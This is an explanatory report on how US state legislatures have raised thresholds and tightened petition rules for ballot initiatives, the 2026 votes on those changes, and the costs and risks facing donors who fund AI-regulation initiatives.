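Florida voters raised the threshold for constitutional amendments to 60 percent in 2006, with 58 percent in favor. Supporters of the change often cited the state's 2002 amendment on pregnant pigs as one that did not belong in a constitution. In 2024 an abortion rights amendment failed with 57 percent of the vote.

Ohio's legislature tried to do the same in August 2023, a few months after it abolished most August elections because so few people vote in them. Its proposal would have required 60 percent of the vote for amendments and signatures from all 88 counties instead of 44. Voters rejected it 57 percent to 43. That November they approved an abortion rights amendment with 57 percent of the vote, which would not have been enough under the proposal.

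A legislature usually needs voters' consent to raise a threshold, because the threshold is in the constitution, but it can often change petition rules by ordinary law. In 2020 Arkansas voters rejected an amendment that would have required petitions to meet a minimum number of signatures in 45 counties instead of 15. In 2023 the legislature raised the number of counties to 50 by ordinary law.

Arkansas added more rules in 2025. Circulators had to check each signer's photo identification and make sure the signer had read the ballot title or heard it read aloud. The title had to be written at or below an eighth-grade reading level, which would be difficult for a measure about training thresholds and dangerous capabilities. A federal judge temporarily blocked several of the rules later that year.

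Florida's 2025 law requires circulators to be US citizens and Florida residents. Campaigns have ten days to hand in each signed form, down from 30, and signers must provide part of their Social Security number or a state identification number. An unregistered person who collects more than 25 forms from people outside their own family commits a felony. These rules would add to the cost of both paid and volunteer drives.

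### The votes of 2026

Voters decided at least nine proposals on the initiative process in 2026.

| State and month | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, June | Limit constitutional measures to one subject | Approved, 66% to 34% |
| Missouri, August | Require initiated amendments to win a majority in all eight congressional districts | Rejected |
| North Dakota, November | Require 60% for constitutional amendments | Rejected, 56% to 44% |
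| South Dakota, November | Require 60% for constitutional amendments | Rejected, 58% to 42% |
| Utah, November | Require 60% for initiatives that raise taxes | Rejected, 62% to 38% in early returns |
| California, November | Require two-thirds for citizens' local taxes that fund specific services | Rejected |
| Idaho, November | Bar initiatives from legalizing marijuana and other drugs | Rejected |
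| Missouri, November | Require 80% of each house and a public vote to change a voter-approved initiative | Approved with nearly 60% |
| Montana, November | Declare the initiative a fundamental right | Approved by about 30 points |

Opposition to the new limits crossed party lines. About four in ten Utah Republicans voted against their own legislators' proposal (Schott, 2026, *4 in 10 Utah Republicans voted against Amendment B*). South Dakota's proposal was the third attempt in eight years to raise the threshold there (Heidelberger, 2026, *Voters Nix Two Legislative Attacks on Direct Democracy*).

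The Missouri district rule would have been the most severe. Each district has about an eighth of the state's voters, so a majority in one district, or little more than 6 percent of voters statewide, could have defeated an amendment that everyone else supported. According to Democracy Docket's *Missouri voters reject ballot measure limiting their power to amend state constitution*, the governor moved the vote to August, reportedly because lower turnout might help the proposal pass. MultiState's *Ballot Measures Playbook* describes this as a common tactic, along with "ballot candy", or combining an unpopular change with a popular one. Missouri's proposal also included a ban on foreign contributions, but neither tactic worked.

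Missouri's Amendment 6 gives voters unusually strong protection and bars legislators from weakening the initiative process. *Missouri voters enact landmark direct democracy protections after GOP crackdown* (Stella, 2026) traces the campaign partly to 2011, when the legislature weakened a voter-approved law on puppy mills. The state's lieutenant governor expects a court challenge. A legal scholar quoted in *To Protect Direct Democracy, Two States Are Mulling a New Approach* (Sabino, 2026) says courts in both Missouri and Montana should now apply strict scrutiny to laws that burden petitions.

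### The legislators' reasons

Legislators complain that outsiders use small states as cheap places to make law. The complaint was fair in South Dakota, where Represent.Us, a Massachusetts group, paid for most of the ethics campaign. But outsiders also fund proposals to limit initiatives. Richard Uihlein, an Illinois businessman, gave $4 million to support Ohio's 2023 proposal. Whoever pays, only a state's residents can vote on its measures, and they can take the donors into account if disclosure is good.

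Another concern is that constitutions fill up with policy that is hard to correct. Republican lawmakers told Michigan Public (2026) that a simple majority makes amendments too easy and therefore too frequent. This is a good argument against putting an AI rule in a constitution. But legislators create part of the problem when they repeal statutes, because campaigners then have a reason to write amendments instead. Amendments are also harder to pass than this complaint implies. In South Dakota only four of 13 proposed measures have passed since 2020, according to DeCock (2026), in *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*

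The forged petitions in Michigan in 2022 showed that fraud is a real problem. Florida's legislature acted after a state report alleged widespread fraud in the 2024 abortion rights petition. Critics reply that forgery was already a crime and that the new penalties also threaten honest volunteers who make mistakes. Checking signatures more carefully would address forgery directly, while a residency rule mainly reduces the number of circulators.

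The strongest complaint is about unfunded mandates, because voters can require a program without deciding what to cut to pay for it. South Dakota's Medicaid amendment obliges the state to cover about 30,000 people even if the federal government pays less. Legislators warned in the South Dakota Secretary of State's *2026 Ballot Question Pamphlet* (2026) that every 10 percent of the cost shifted to the state would take about $36 million a year from other needs. They asked voters to end the obligation if federal funding fell below 90 percent, and voters refused. A measure that raises its own revenue largely avoids this objection, so an AI measure funded by fees on developers would be easier to defend than one that relied entirely on the state budget.

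### What protection is worth to a donor

Suppose an AI law would be worth $100 million to a donor if it lasted, but the donor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the legislature will weaken it to a fifth of that value. The expected loss is 30 percent of $80 million, or $24 million. The donor can compare that figure with the cost of each way to reduce the risk.

| Protection | Assumption | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
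|---|---|---|---|
| Money kept for defense | Halves the chance of repeal | $12 million | $3 million |
| A second measure if the legislature guts the law | Has a 50% chance of restoring its full value | $12 million | $6 million, or 30% of a $20 million campaign |
| A state that bars repeal | Removes the risk | $24 million | The extra cost of campaigning there, plus the harm from mistakes that nobody can fix |

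Money for defending the initiative after it passes is the best value in this example. It would pay for lobbyists and local allies for several legislative sessions, and perhaps for a quick referendum petition against a repeal. The donor should commit it before the election and give most of it to a 501(c)(4) group, since opposing a bill is lobbying.

A second measure is less reliable than it appears in the table, as supporters in South Dakota found in 2018. But a donor has to pay for it only if the legislature acts, and legislators may hesitate to act if they know the money is available.

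Choosing a protected state can be worth a great deal, but only if the law is well drafted. If being unable to fix mistakes would cost the donor $15 million in expected value, the protection is worth only $9 million in extra campaign spending. Arizona at least lets three-fourths of each house correct a law. Missouri now requires 80 percent and another statewide vote, so it is a poor place for a detailed AI statute, even though the statute would be very safe from repeal.

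Donors should also adjust the 30 percent for the state. The legislatures in South Dakota, Utah and Missouri had opposed the policies from the start. A measure with sponsors in both parties, or one that the legislature nearly passed itself, probably faces a much lower risk.

### Would AI money provoke new limits?

Legislators seem to react most strongly when voters pass, or are about to pass, something the majority party opposes. The total amount spent does not seem to provoke them. Campaigns spent a record of nearly $1 billion on California's 14 propositions in 2026, according to Turlock Journal's *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (2026), yet California still lets a simple majority pass a statewide initiative. Idaho's 2018 Medicaid campaign was far cheaper and relied heavily on volunteers, but the legislature responded in 2021 by requiring signatures from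 all 35 legislative districts instead of 18. The state Supreme Court later struck down the rule.

Money from outside the state or country can also prompt limits on who may fund ballot campaigns. Ohio's 2024 ban on foreign money followed campaigns funded partly by the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which had received large sums from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss. In 2018, after the fight over the ethics law, South Dakota's House speaker sponsored an initiative to ban out-of-state contributions to ballot campaigns. It passed with 56 percent of the vote, but a federal judge struck it down the next year.

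Voters who protect their own power to make laws may still support limits on outside donors. Rich AI company employees in San Francisco who funded measures in several smaller states at once would be an easy target for such limits. Legislators could respond with stricter disclosure and petition rules, which many states can adopt without a public vote. They could also try to remove AI from the initiative process, as Idaho's legislature tried to do with drugs, though voters would probably have to approve that.

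New limits would also hurt groups that had nothing to do with AI, including those that use initiatives for health care and wages. A donor can reduce the risk by starting in California, where most likely donors live, and entering another state only when local groups want the measure and can raise some of the money.
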